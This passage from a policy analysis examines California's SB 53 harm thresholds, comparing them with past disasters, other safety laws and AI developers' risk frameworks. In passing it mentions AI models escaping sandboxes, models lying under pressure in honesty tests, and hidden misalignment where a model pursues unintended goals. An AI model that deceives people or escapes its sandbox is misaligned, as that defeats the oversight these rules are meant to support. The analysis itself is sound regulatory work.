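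Bonta's lawsuit supports part of this reply, because neither of his claims against OpenAI requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. He wants an injunction, which could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's civil penalties only punish particular breaches. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over alleged harm to children and dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press.

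But the same lawsuit shows a weakness in relying on other laws, because officials can't use them until they find out about a problem. Bonta began with an incident that Hugging Face and OpenAI had made public, and needed subpoenas to learn more. He accuses OpenAI of answering them with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. He seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which may matter little to OpenAI unless the court counts very many violations.

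Employees could supply some of the missing information, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that SB 53's high harm threshold also limits what they can supply. An employee worried about repeated small escapes from a sandbox would have to connect them to a possible catastrophe or have reason to believe that the company had broken the act.

The reply is therefore more convincing for risk assessments than for incident reports. Assessing a danger takes expert staff and months of testing, so it makes sense to limit that duty to a few large dangers. A short report about an event that has already happened takes much less work, and it may be the only way for officials responsible for other laws to learn of the event. Arnold and Llerena suggest dividing the duties this way, requiring simple reports for a wide range of incidents and more demanding disclosures for narrower categories.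 They would have developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or expose a failure of safety or security. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet that test, although its harm fell far below California's thresholds.

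## How large are 50 casualties and $1 billion beside past disasters and other safety laws?

The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway exceeded California's 50-casualty threshold, but only because SB 53 counts serious injuries along with deaths. The anthrax letters of 2001 caused far fewer than 50 casualties. NotPetya, a destructive computer worm released in 2017, probably caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed millions of computers, cost several billion dollars, but most of that was lost business, which the statute probably doesn't count.

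AI played no part in any of these events, so the comparison is only about the size of the harm.

| Event | Casualties | Estimated cost | More than 50 casualties? | More than $1 billion in property damage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 13 or 14 deaths, at least 54 critical or severe cases | Little property damage | Yes, counting serious injuries | No |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths, 17 other infections | $320 million for decontamination, over $1 billion in all | No | Probably not |
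| NotPetya, 2017 | No confirmed deaths | About $10 billion | No | Probably |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No confirmed deaths | $5.4 billion for large US companies alone | No | Only if lost income counts |

### Sarin and anthrax

On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult punctured bags of liquid sarin, a nerve agent, on five rush-hour trains. The attack is usually said to have killed 13 people, or 14 including a woman who died in 2020 after 25 years of severe disability. By a widely cited count, hospitals saw 5,510 people and classed 17 of them as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderately ill. Many of the others were frightened but had little or no exposure.

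The attack's 54 critical and severe cases, which probably include some of the dead, are barely above the 51 that SB 53 requires. The total would pass 1,000 if a court also treated the moderately ill as seriously injured, but it would be far below the threshold if only deaths counted.

The cult's sarin was impure, and its members released it by puncturing the bags with sharpened umbrella tips. A purer batch on the same trains could have killed many more people, so a developer assessing this kind of danger beforehand would more easily reach 50 casualties.

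The anthrax letters went to news organisations and two US senators in September and October 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Even if all 22 count, the total is less than half the statute's threshold.

The property threshold is harder to apply to the letters. Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia estimated in 2012 that decontaminating the buildings cost about $320 million, while an FBI estimate put the total damage above $1 billion. Decontamination counts as property damage on any ordinary reading. New screening equipment at other mail centres and working days lost to office closures fit that term much less naturally. The letters therefore probably fall below both thresholds, although few people would call them a minor incident.

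### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies around the world and scrambled the data on their computers beyond recovery. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion but did not publish how much of that was destroyed property and how much was lost business.

NotPetya passes California's threshold if more than a tenth of that estimate was property damage, which is probably the case. The drug company Merck, one of the largest victims, reported that the attack reduced its 2017 sales by about $260 million and added about $285 million in other costs, after some insurance payments. Not all of those other costs were for damaged property, but property damage would have to be a very small share of worldwide losses to total less than $1 billion.

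This assumes that the worm's release was a single incident. If each company's losses were counted separately, perhaps only Merck's would come near the threshold, since it later claimed about $1.4 billion in a dispute with its insurers. Most of the other large victims reported losses in the hundreds of millions. The shipping company Maersk expected to lose $200 million to $300 million, much of it from lost business.

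On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. But the update did not destroy the computers, and in most cases staff could fix a machine by restarting it and deleting one file.

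Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and reported that the outage lost it about $380 million in revenue and added $170 million in expenses, such as reimbursing passengers. Almost none of this was for broken equipment. The outage as a whole caused several billion dollars in property damage if lost income counts, but probably far less than $1 billion if it doesn't, unless a court decides that losing the use of a computer for a day is itself a "loss of" property.

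If an AI model caused an outage like this by mistake, it would probably fall outside the definition anyway, as an ordinary accident.

### Figures in other safety laws

Several older safety laws include casualty or damage figures. Most are far lower than California's, and they mainly determine what happens after an event.

| Law | Casualties | Damage | What the figure triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
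| Seveso III directive (EU) | 1 death, or 6 people on site or 1 person off site in hospital for at least 24 hours | €2 million on site or €500,000 off site | The national government must notify the European Commission |
| "Extraordinary nuclear occurrence" rule (US) | 5 people off site dead or in hospital within 30 days | $5 million off site in total, or $2.5 million for one person | The operator loses some legal defences |
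| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (US) | None | More than $5 million | The Treasury may certify an act of terrorism |
| Production accident rules (China), highest class | 30 deaths or 100 serious injuries | 100 million yuan, about $14 million | The national government investigates |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 deaths and serious injuries | More than $1 billion | The developer must assess the danger beforehand and report some incidents |

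The Seveso III directive (2012) is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. It covers industrial sites that hold at least a set amount of a dangerous substance, such as 10 tonnes of chlorine, just as SB 53 covers models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

The directive defines a "major accident" as one leading to "serious danger" to health or the environment, without giving a figure. Sites with the largest quantities must work out how such accidents could happen and show that they have taken precautions. Annex VI sets numerical thresholds for reporting, and governments must report an accident that meets any one of them to the Commission within a year. The annex also measures disruption in person-hours instead of money. If an accident forces 200 people to leave their homes for three hours, the government must report it because the total of 600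 person-hours exceeds the threshold of 500.

The figures also don't limit the power to close a site. Article 19 requires governments to prohibit the use of a site whose precautions against major accidents are "seriously deficient", regardless of how many casualties are foreseeable. The two US federal proposals that would let the government suspend an AI model have no such rule.

Sections 140.84 and 140.85 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations set out when a nuclear operator can no longer avoid paying compensation by arguing that it was not at fault. The commission must find that enough radiation or radioactive material has left the site and that the harm exceeds one of the rule's figures. A third way to meet this damage test is for 50 or more people to lose at least $5,000 each, with at least $1 million in total. The rule thus specifies how to add up losses spread over many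 victims, which SB 53 does not.

The nuclear rule also counts the loss of use of affected property and the cost of protective measures as damage. California's legislators could have settled much of the uncertainty about business losses with a similar clause. The nuclear figures are low, but the radiation test still excludes many accidents. In 1980, the commission decided that the Three Mile Island accident did not qualify, because too little radiation had left the site.

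China's rules on production accidents, which the State Council issued in 2007, create four classes:

| Class | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic losses | Who investigates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Particularly serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million yuan or more | National government |
| Serious | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million yuan | Provincial government |
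| Relatively serious | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million yuan | City government |
| Ordinary | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million yuan | County government |

An accident goes into the highest class it reaches on any of the three measures. Deaths and injuries are separate measures, so an accident with 40 deaths is in the highest class, while one with 60 serious injuries and no deaths is in the class below. Under California's definition, the accident with 60 injuries exceeds the threshold, but the one with 40 deaths doesn't unless at least 11 other people are seriously hurt.

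### Terrorism insurance

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers largely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), under which the government shares insurers' losses from a very large attack. Webel (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, told a House subcommittee that the Treasury Secretary must first certify the attack, which requires more than $5 million in losses. Federal payments begin only if the year's losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million, and each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums on the relevant kinds of insurance.

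Suppose a company with $500 million in those premiums pays $300 million in claims after an attack, and the $200 million threshold has been met. Its deductible is $100 million, and the government pays 80 percent of the other $200 million, or $160 million. The Secretary could also certify an attack that caused $50 million in losses, but the government would pay nothing because the losses are below the $200 million threshold. The certification figure can be low partly because the higher thresholds limit how much certifying an attack costs the government.

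TRIA has no casualty figure. Because it does not cover life or health insurance, a poisoning that killed many people could produce smaller losses under the act than a bomb that destroyed an empty office building. Webel noted that most of the commercial policies TRIA covers would exclude damage from nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological causes, which leaves out much of the harm in SB 53's weapons clause.

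Under TRIA, the kind of attack matters as well as its size. The Treasury has never certified an attack, and *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), a statement from Congress's audit agency, describes why the Treasury might be unable to certify a cyberattack. Stealing data may not be violent or dangerous, criminals may want money and not to influence the government, and the damage may be on a server outside the US. A worm released for ransom could therefore cause $2 billion in property damage, exceeding SB 53's figure, without qualifying under TRIA.

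### Why is California's figure higher?

A low threshold makes sense for a duty to report or investigate, because the harm has already happened and someone can count it. Small accidents can also reveal a fault before it causes a large accident. Seveso III and China's rules are the closest examples. The figures in the nuclear rule and TRIA determine who pays, which is also decided after the event.

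California's figures mainly define what a developer must foresee, and a high threshold keeps that task manageable. A law can define this without a number. Seveso III requires operators to plan for major accidents, which it defines only in words.

SB 53's reporting rules compare less favourably with older safety laws. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 40 people and injured nobody else, the developer would probably not have to report it, whereas national investigators would examine a Chinese factory accident with the same death toll. The rules on stolen weights and loss of control are much closer to the older laws, since one injury is enough to trigger them.

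The property figure is also more unusual than the casualty figure. California's casualty threshold is about ten times the nuclear rule's, but its property threshold is 200 times as high. Its casualty threshold is less than twice the number of deaths in China's highest class, while its property threshold is about 70 times as high. One reasonable argument for the difference is that computer failures can become expensive very quickly. If the threshold were $5 million, as in the nuclear rule, many successful ransomware attacks on large companies would be catastrophes under the statute.

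### How much property damage equals one casualty?

Dividing SB 53's two figures gives an implied exchange rate:

$1 billion ÷ 50 people = $20 million per person

US agencies put a dollar value on preventing deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's figure, called the value of a statistical life, was $13.7 million in 2024 prices. It is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, not on what a particular person is worth. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

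California's $1 billion property threshold is about 46 percent higher than the value of 50 statistical lives, which is $685 million at the department's figure of $13.7 million each. When the bill's threshold was 100 people, the ratio was $10 million per person, below the department's figure.

The comparison is only rough, mainly because SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death. The Department of Transportation values an injury that it classes as "serious" at 10.5 percent of a death, or about $1.4 million. At the department's values, 51 deaths come to about $699 million and 51 serious injuries to about $73 million, but either would exceed the casualty threshold. The $1 billion property threshold is almost 14 times the value of those 51 injuries.

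SB 53 also doesn't combine the two kinds of harm. An attack that causes exactly 50 casualties and exactly $1 billion in damage exceeds neither threshold. Legislators apparently did not derive the two figures from a common measure, so the ratio of $20 million per casualty is better understood as a by-product than as California's judgement of what a life is worth.

### What does inflation do to the threshold?

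SB 53's $1 billion figure does not rise with prices. With inflation of 3 percent a year, its value after ten years in today's money would be:

$1 billion ÷ 1.03^10 ≈ $744 million

Over ten years of such inflation, the $1 billion threshold would lose about a quarter of its value, so the definition of catastrophic risk would gradually cover smaller disasters. An attack that would do $800 million in damage today would by then do about $1.08 billion, enough to exceed the threshold. The threshold would have to rise to about $1.34 billion to keep its original value. Inflation would not affect the casualty threshold, so the exchange rate between the two would fall from $20 million per person to about $14.9 million in today's money.

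Inflation has already eroded TRIA's $5 million certification threshold, which has not changed since 2002. Webel calculated that it would have been nearly $9 million in 2025 if it had kept up with consumer prices. In June 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would raise it to $10 million for attacks from 2029 onwards. The bill's sponsor, Mike Flood, said the change would keep the threshold "in line with inflation" (Congressional Record, 2026). This is consistent with growth of 3 percent a year from 2025, which would bring $9 million to about $10.1 million in 2029.

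The House passed the bill by 373 votes to 15, according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes a committee amendment that would have raised the threshold for payments from $200 million to $250 million and cut the government's share of losses from 80 to 70 percent. The committee rejected it by 49 votes to 2.

The Senate passed its own extension on 28 September (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills would keep the program running until 2034, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Congress had apparently not yet agreed on one text by early December.

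Congress has to revisit TRIA every few years because the program expires, but it extended the law four times without changing the $5 million figure. SB 53 has no expiry date, so California's legislators will have no scheduled occasion to reconsider the $1 billion figure.

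## How can a developer tell beforehand whether a model could cause that much harm?

A developer can test whether its model solves virology problems, finds flaws in software or lies under pressure. It cannot test directly whether the model will harm more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage, so it has to judge what someone could do with those abilities. SB 53 leaves that judgement to the large developers it covers. According to AGORA's copy, the statute lets them use several tiers of capability threshold but does not specify which capabilities matter or how to connect them to that much harm.

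### From a disaster to a test

Most developers start with a possible disaster and list the steps someone would have to complete to cause it. They then identify the steps at which most people would fail and ask which of those a model could help with. A capability threshold describes a model that would remove one of these obstacles, and developers use tests to estimate whether a particular model has reached it.

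A framework from xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, applies the method to biological weapons. The company divides the work of making one into planning, design, building and testing, with repeated attempts, then names steps its models must not substantially help with, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies or carrying out certain laboratory methods. Outside specialists, including the RAND research institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio, helped xAI choose these steps.

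xAI measured its models' abilities with public benchmarks. One has practical questions about virology laboratory work, written by dozens of experts. Another gives the model a laboratory protocol with one mistake in it, which the model has to find. For hacking, xAI used a set of 40 professional-level challenges.

A high score on these tests is weak evidence that a model could cause a disaster. A model that finds mistakes in a protocol might help a novice complete one, but the novice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A low score is more informative, because a model that cannot find the mistakes is unlikely to be much help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats test results the same way. Some results can rule out a dangerous capability. Others only suggest that the model may have it, and staff then look for more evidence. OpenAI also treats the best performance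 its testers get from a model as the minimum the model can do, since users may find better methods later.

As models improve, developers find it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

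OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for hacking. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level.

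Developers can hardly test for some dangers. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. xAI concluded in December 2025 that its models posed an acceptable nuclear risk, largely because governments control the materials and the secret information. SB 53 lists nuclear weapons alongside biological ones, but a developer's assessment of nuclear risk depends much more on these government controls than on tests of the model.

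### How much harm do developers have in mind?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These five have differed considerably on how bad a disaster must be to count.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If that means at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, these thresholds are 40 and 200 times California's. OpenAI's measure of damage is also broader than California's, because "economic damage" would ordinarily include lost income.

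OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework uses California's figures but shortens them to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or losses, leaving out the serious injuries that the statute also counts. The Tokyo sarin attack, which killed 13 or 14 people, would therefore fall below the framework's casualty figure, although it exceeds the statute's. This may be only a loose summary, because OpenAI lists the figures as an example and says elsewhere that the framework covers catastrophic risk as California defines it. But staff who used the short version would underestimate chemical attacks, which can injure many more people than they kill.

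OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the "foundation" of its approach, so the company now works with two standards of harm. For hacking, however, the two documents set nearly identical capability thresholds. The newer framework's highest tier covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on them from a general instruction. Help Net Security describes much the same abilities at the older framework's "critical" level.

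OpenAI therefore uses about the same threshold for a disaster with 51 deaths as for one with thousands. This could be reasonable, since a test of hacking skill is unlikely to show how many people an attack would hurt. But it suggests that California's figures have had little effect on OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July rejects the statutory definition of "catastrophic risk" for its own purposes and uses the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the policy's benchmark is an event with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

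A model meets Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. It meets the threshold for new weapons if it could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what it could have done with the best AI models of 2023.

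A model crosses another of Anthropic's thresholds if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. This threshold isn't directly connected to casualties, but Anthropic worries that faster progress would bring the other dangers sooner. The ability fits poorly into California's definition because a developer could find it in a model without being able to describe a single incident that would hurt more than 50 people.

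xAI quoted California's definition in full in its December 2025 framework and also set numerical pass marks. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in a test of whether models lie under pressure.

These pass marks are easy to check, but they are a poor guide to the size of a disaster. Suppose a user rephrases a refused question 20 times and has an independent 5 percent chance of an answer each time. The chance of getting at least one answer is:

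1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

In practice, the attempts would not be independent, and a model that refused once might refuse every time. But a low answer rate does not show that the safeguards would stop a persistent user. The pass mark for lying is even weaker, because a model could lie in 49 percent of cases and still pass.

By June 2026, xAI had moved closer to the EU's approach. The sections on assessing and accepting risk in its framework (xAI, 2026) use the Code's terms and contain neither California's harm figures nor the earlier pass marks. In those sections, xAI promises to estimate probability and severity and to set acceptance criteria with a safety margin, but it gives no values. In December 2025, xAI had judged its models less capable at hacking than a human professional, but in June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help.

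Google DeepMind and Meta also described severe harm in words in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and hacking referred to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill, and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one. It is hard for a model to meet that test if a rival's model offers the same help. SB 53 makes no exception for cases where a rival's model is equally dangerous.

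| Framework | Harm it refers to | Example of a capability threshold or pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses | Helping novices create known biological or chemical threats |
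| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) | Threats to human existence or global stability; COVID-19 as the yardstick for new weapons | Replacing rare experts in weapons development |
| xAI (December 2025) | California's full definition, among other harms | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
| xAI (June 2026) | No figure in its criteria for accepting risk | Risk tiers, with no published values in those criteria |
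| Google DeepMind (2025) | Harm "at severe scale" | Helping attackers with low to medium resources |
| Meta (2025) | Large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible harm | "Uniquely enabling" a catastrophic scenario |

### What changed after SB 53 took effect?

SB 53 has had a clearer effect on what companies publish than on where they set their risk thresholds. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers hacking, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and has its own tiers. The framework is separate from the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic kept as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. OpenAI made a similar split in May.

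A company can write one document to meet the legal standard and use a separate voluntary policy to pursue a different standard. It can then revise the voluntary policy without changing the document that California can enforce.

The first public dispute over compliance was about a capability threshold, not a casualty estimate. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model in the "high" category for hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, and that OpenAI disagreed, saying the wording of its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous. California requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so an unclear threshold in that framework can make it unclear what the law requires of the developer.

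Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. It still judged that they had "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and independent audits. OpenAI's thresholds may change again. In August 2026, the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

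### Setting a capability threshold from a tolerable risk

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that a company should set a limit on acceptable risk, which they call a risk threshold, before it decides which abilities are too dangerous. For example, a company might require that its model not raise the probability of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

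They reason that a capability matters only because of the harm it could lead to. A company that starts from capabilities may set a threshold far too high or too low without noticing. But risk is much harder to estimate than capability, so they advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mostly on the capability thresholds for decisions such as whether to release a model. They think regulators should eventually define how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears much of it.

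A simplified example shows how the calculation could work. Suppose a company is worried about chemical attacks that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It estimates that five groups a year attempt one. Of these, 30 percent obtain the materials, 5 percent of those manage to make the weapon, 30 percent of those avoid discovery, and 20 percent of the remaining groups release it effectively. The expected number of attacks a year is:

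5 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0045

With a 5 percent success rate for making the weapon, the estimate is about one attack every 220 years. If a model raised that rate to 25 percent, the estimate would be 0.0225 attacks per year, or one every 44 years.

Now suppose the company will accept no more than one attack every 100 years. If *p* is the share of groups that succeed in making the weapon, the limit is:

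5 × 0.3 × *p* × 0.3 × 0.2 ≤ 0.01

*p* ≤ 0.11

The company could therefore set its capability threshold at a model that raises this success rate to 11 percent. It might test the model in a trial where novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. The threshold depends on the other estimates, and would fall to less than 4 percent if 60 percent of releases would be effective instead of 20 percent.

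The size of the disaster matters too. Suppose only 2 percent of releases would hurt thousands of people. If the company accepts such a disaster at most once in 1,000 years, the threshold for *p* is again 11 percent. OpenAI could similarly justify using the same threshold for disasters of very different sizes if it wanted the larger ones to be correspondingly rarer. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* does not state how rare the larger or smaller ones should be.

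### How rare should a disaster be?

Regulators of other dangerous technologies often specify an acceptable probability for serious accidents. Under US aviation guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner is acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one instance of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

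For accidents that could kill many people at once, safety engineers draw an F-N curve, which shows how often per year (*F*) an accident is expected to kill at least *N* people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and treat a site as too dangerous if its curve rises above the limit.

In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The number of deaths is almost the same as California's casualty figure, but the British proposal includes a probability. If larger accidents must be rarer in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit is:

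*F* = 0.01 ÷ *N*

| Deaths | Highest tolerable frequency |
| --- | --- |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 years |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 years |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million years |

Under Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer.

*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, applied this kind of comparison to an early version of Anthropic's policy. It used a range of annual risk from 0.01 percent to 0.00000001 percent and concluded that Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than the top of that range. The highest figure is a million times the lowest, so anyone borrowing a standard from other industries still has to choose between very different levels of risk.

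IAPS also noted that Anthropic sometimes used a relative limit, such as keeping the risk of AI misuse close to the risk of misuse without AI. A relative limit is easier to estimate, but it permits a large risk if the risk without AI is already large.

### Sixty casualties or 100,000?

Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance each year of contributing to an attack with 60 casualties. Another has a 0.01 percent chance of contributing to one with 100,000. Their expected casualties each year are:

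0.01 × 60 = 0.6

0.0001 × 100,000 = 10

Both attacks exceed California's casualty figure, and the second model's expected casualties are almost 17 times the first's. But a developer might decide that a 1 percent chance is "material" and a 1 in 10,000 chance is not. It would then assess the first model's risk as catastrophic and leave out the second's.

Both risks would exceed the British limit if all the casualties were deaths. The first is 60 times the tolerable frequency for a disaster of its size, and the second is 1,000 times. The comparison shows how much more informative a limit is when it includes a probability as well as a number of deaths. However, the British standard was written for a single industrial site, so it does not establish what society should accept from an AI model.

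SB 53 also leaves several choices about the calculation to the developer:

- **The period.** A 1 percent yearly chance, if it stays the same, becomes almost 10 percent over ten years.
- **The models counted.** If ten companies each release a model with an independent 0.01 percent chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance is about 0.1 percent.
- **The safeguards.** A model might pose a large risk without its filters and a small one with them. OpenAI bases its release decisions on the risk that remains after safeguards.
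- **The uncertainty.** A developer might have a best estimate of 0.01 percent but be unable to exclude 1 percent.

In the EU, the Code also leaves these choices to companies in its risk tiers and acceptance criteria, although the AI Office can question them. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to compare a model's benefits with the probability and size of catastrophic harm, but it doesn't set a standard probability either.

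### What have numerical risk models found?

Researchers have begun to estimate the kind of probabilities that the statute leaves out. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, and 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

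That is an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The experts' median estimate fell to 0.4 percent when they assumed both safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

The study also shows how quickly such forecasts can go wrong. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the study's later testing suggested that a model released in April 2025 had already done so. The experts' estimate of 1.5 percent might still be right, but it seems to have become relevant years earlier than most of them expected.

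In December 2025, Steve Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI published nine numerical models of cyberattack risk. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. The researchers asked experts to estimate how a given score on hacking benchmarks would change each part of the risk. They used a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They also had language models play the part of experts and make the same estimates.

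The researchers then ran the calculation many times, with values drawn from the range of estimates, to get a distribution instead of a single answer. They found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and let attackers reach more targets, though which of these raised the risk most depended on the type of attack. The method links a test score to damage in dollars, which most developers' frameworks don't do. The simulated experts are probably its weakest part, because language models trained on similar text may all make the same mistake.

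Small doubts about each step can produce a very wide final range. In the earlier chemical-weapon example, suppose the true probability of each of the four steps could be three times the estimate or a third of it. If all four errors went the same way, the result would be wrong by a factor of 3^4, or 81. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a typical combined error would be a factor of about 9. With an error of that size, the estimate of one attack every 44 years would be consistent with anything from one every 5 years to one every 400.

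### Are such estimates good enough for a law?

Sceptics can point to that range and say that no court should rely on it. Aircraft engineers have records of how often parts fail, but nobody has a comparable record of large attacks that used AI. Unlike mechanical parts, attackers also change their methods when defenders block one route. If a law banned models above a 0.01 percent yearly risk, a company could hire experts who estimated 0.005 percent and the state could hire others who estimated 0.05 percent, leaving a judge little basis for choosing between them.

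A number can also make a weak judgement look scientific. In the chemical-weapon example, a company could change one assumption from 30 to 10 percent and cut the final risk estimate by two-thirds, and an outsider might not notice. Capability thresholds are harder to manipulate this way because other people can repeat a test.

The main reply is that a company makes the same assumptions when it describes risk in words, but they are harder to see. Headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describe one kind of hidden misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) as "very unlikely" and harm from it as "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5 percent and another 0.1 percent. With numbers, readers can see where they disagree, find the step that causes the disagreement and look for evidence about it. If a company assumes that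 5 percent of novices could make a weapon and a trial finds 15 percent, the company has to change its estimate or explain why the trial was misleading.

Estimates of how much a model changes the risk are also more reliable than estimates of the total risk. In the same example, the model made a successful attack five times as likely by improving one step. That ratio stays the same even if the company is badly wrong about the number of groups or their chance of avoiding discovery, as long as the model doesn't affect either. An estimate too rough to show whether the risk is above 0.01 percent may still show that one model is several times as dangerous as another, or which safeguard would reduce the risk most.

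The sceptics seem right to oppose using an exact probability to ban a model or impose a penalty, at least with present methods, but their objections are weaker against disclosure. California could require a large developer to publish the range of probabilities it considered, the assumptions behind that range and the level at which it treats a risk as "material". The statute would still set no maximum probability, but the state could see whether one company dismissed a 1 in 1,000 chance that another treated as catastrophic.
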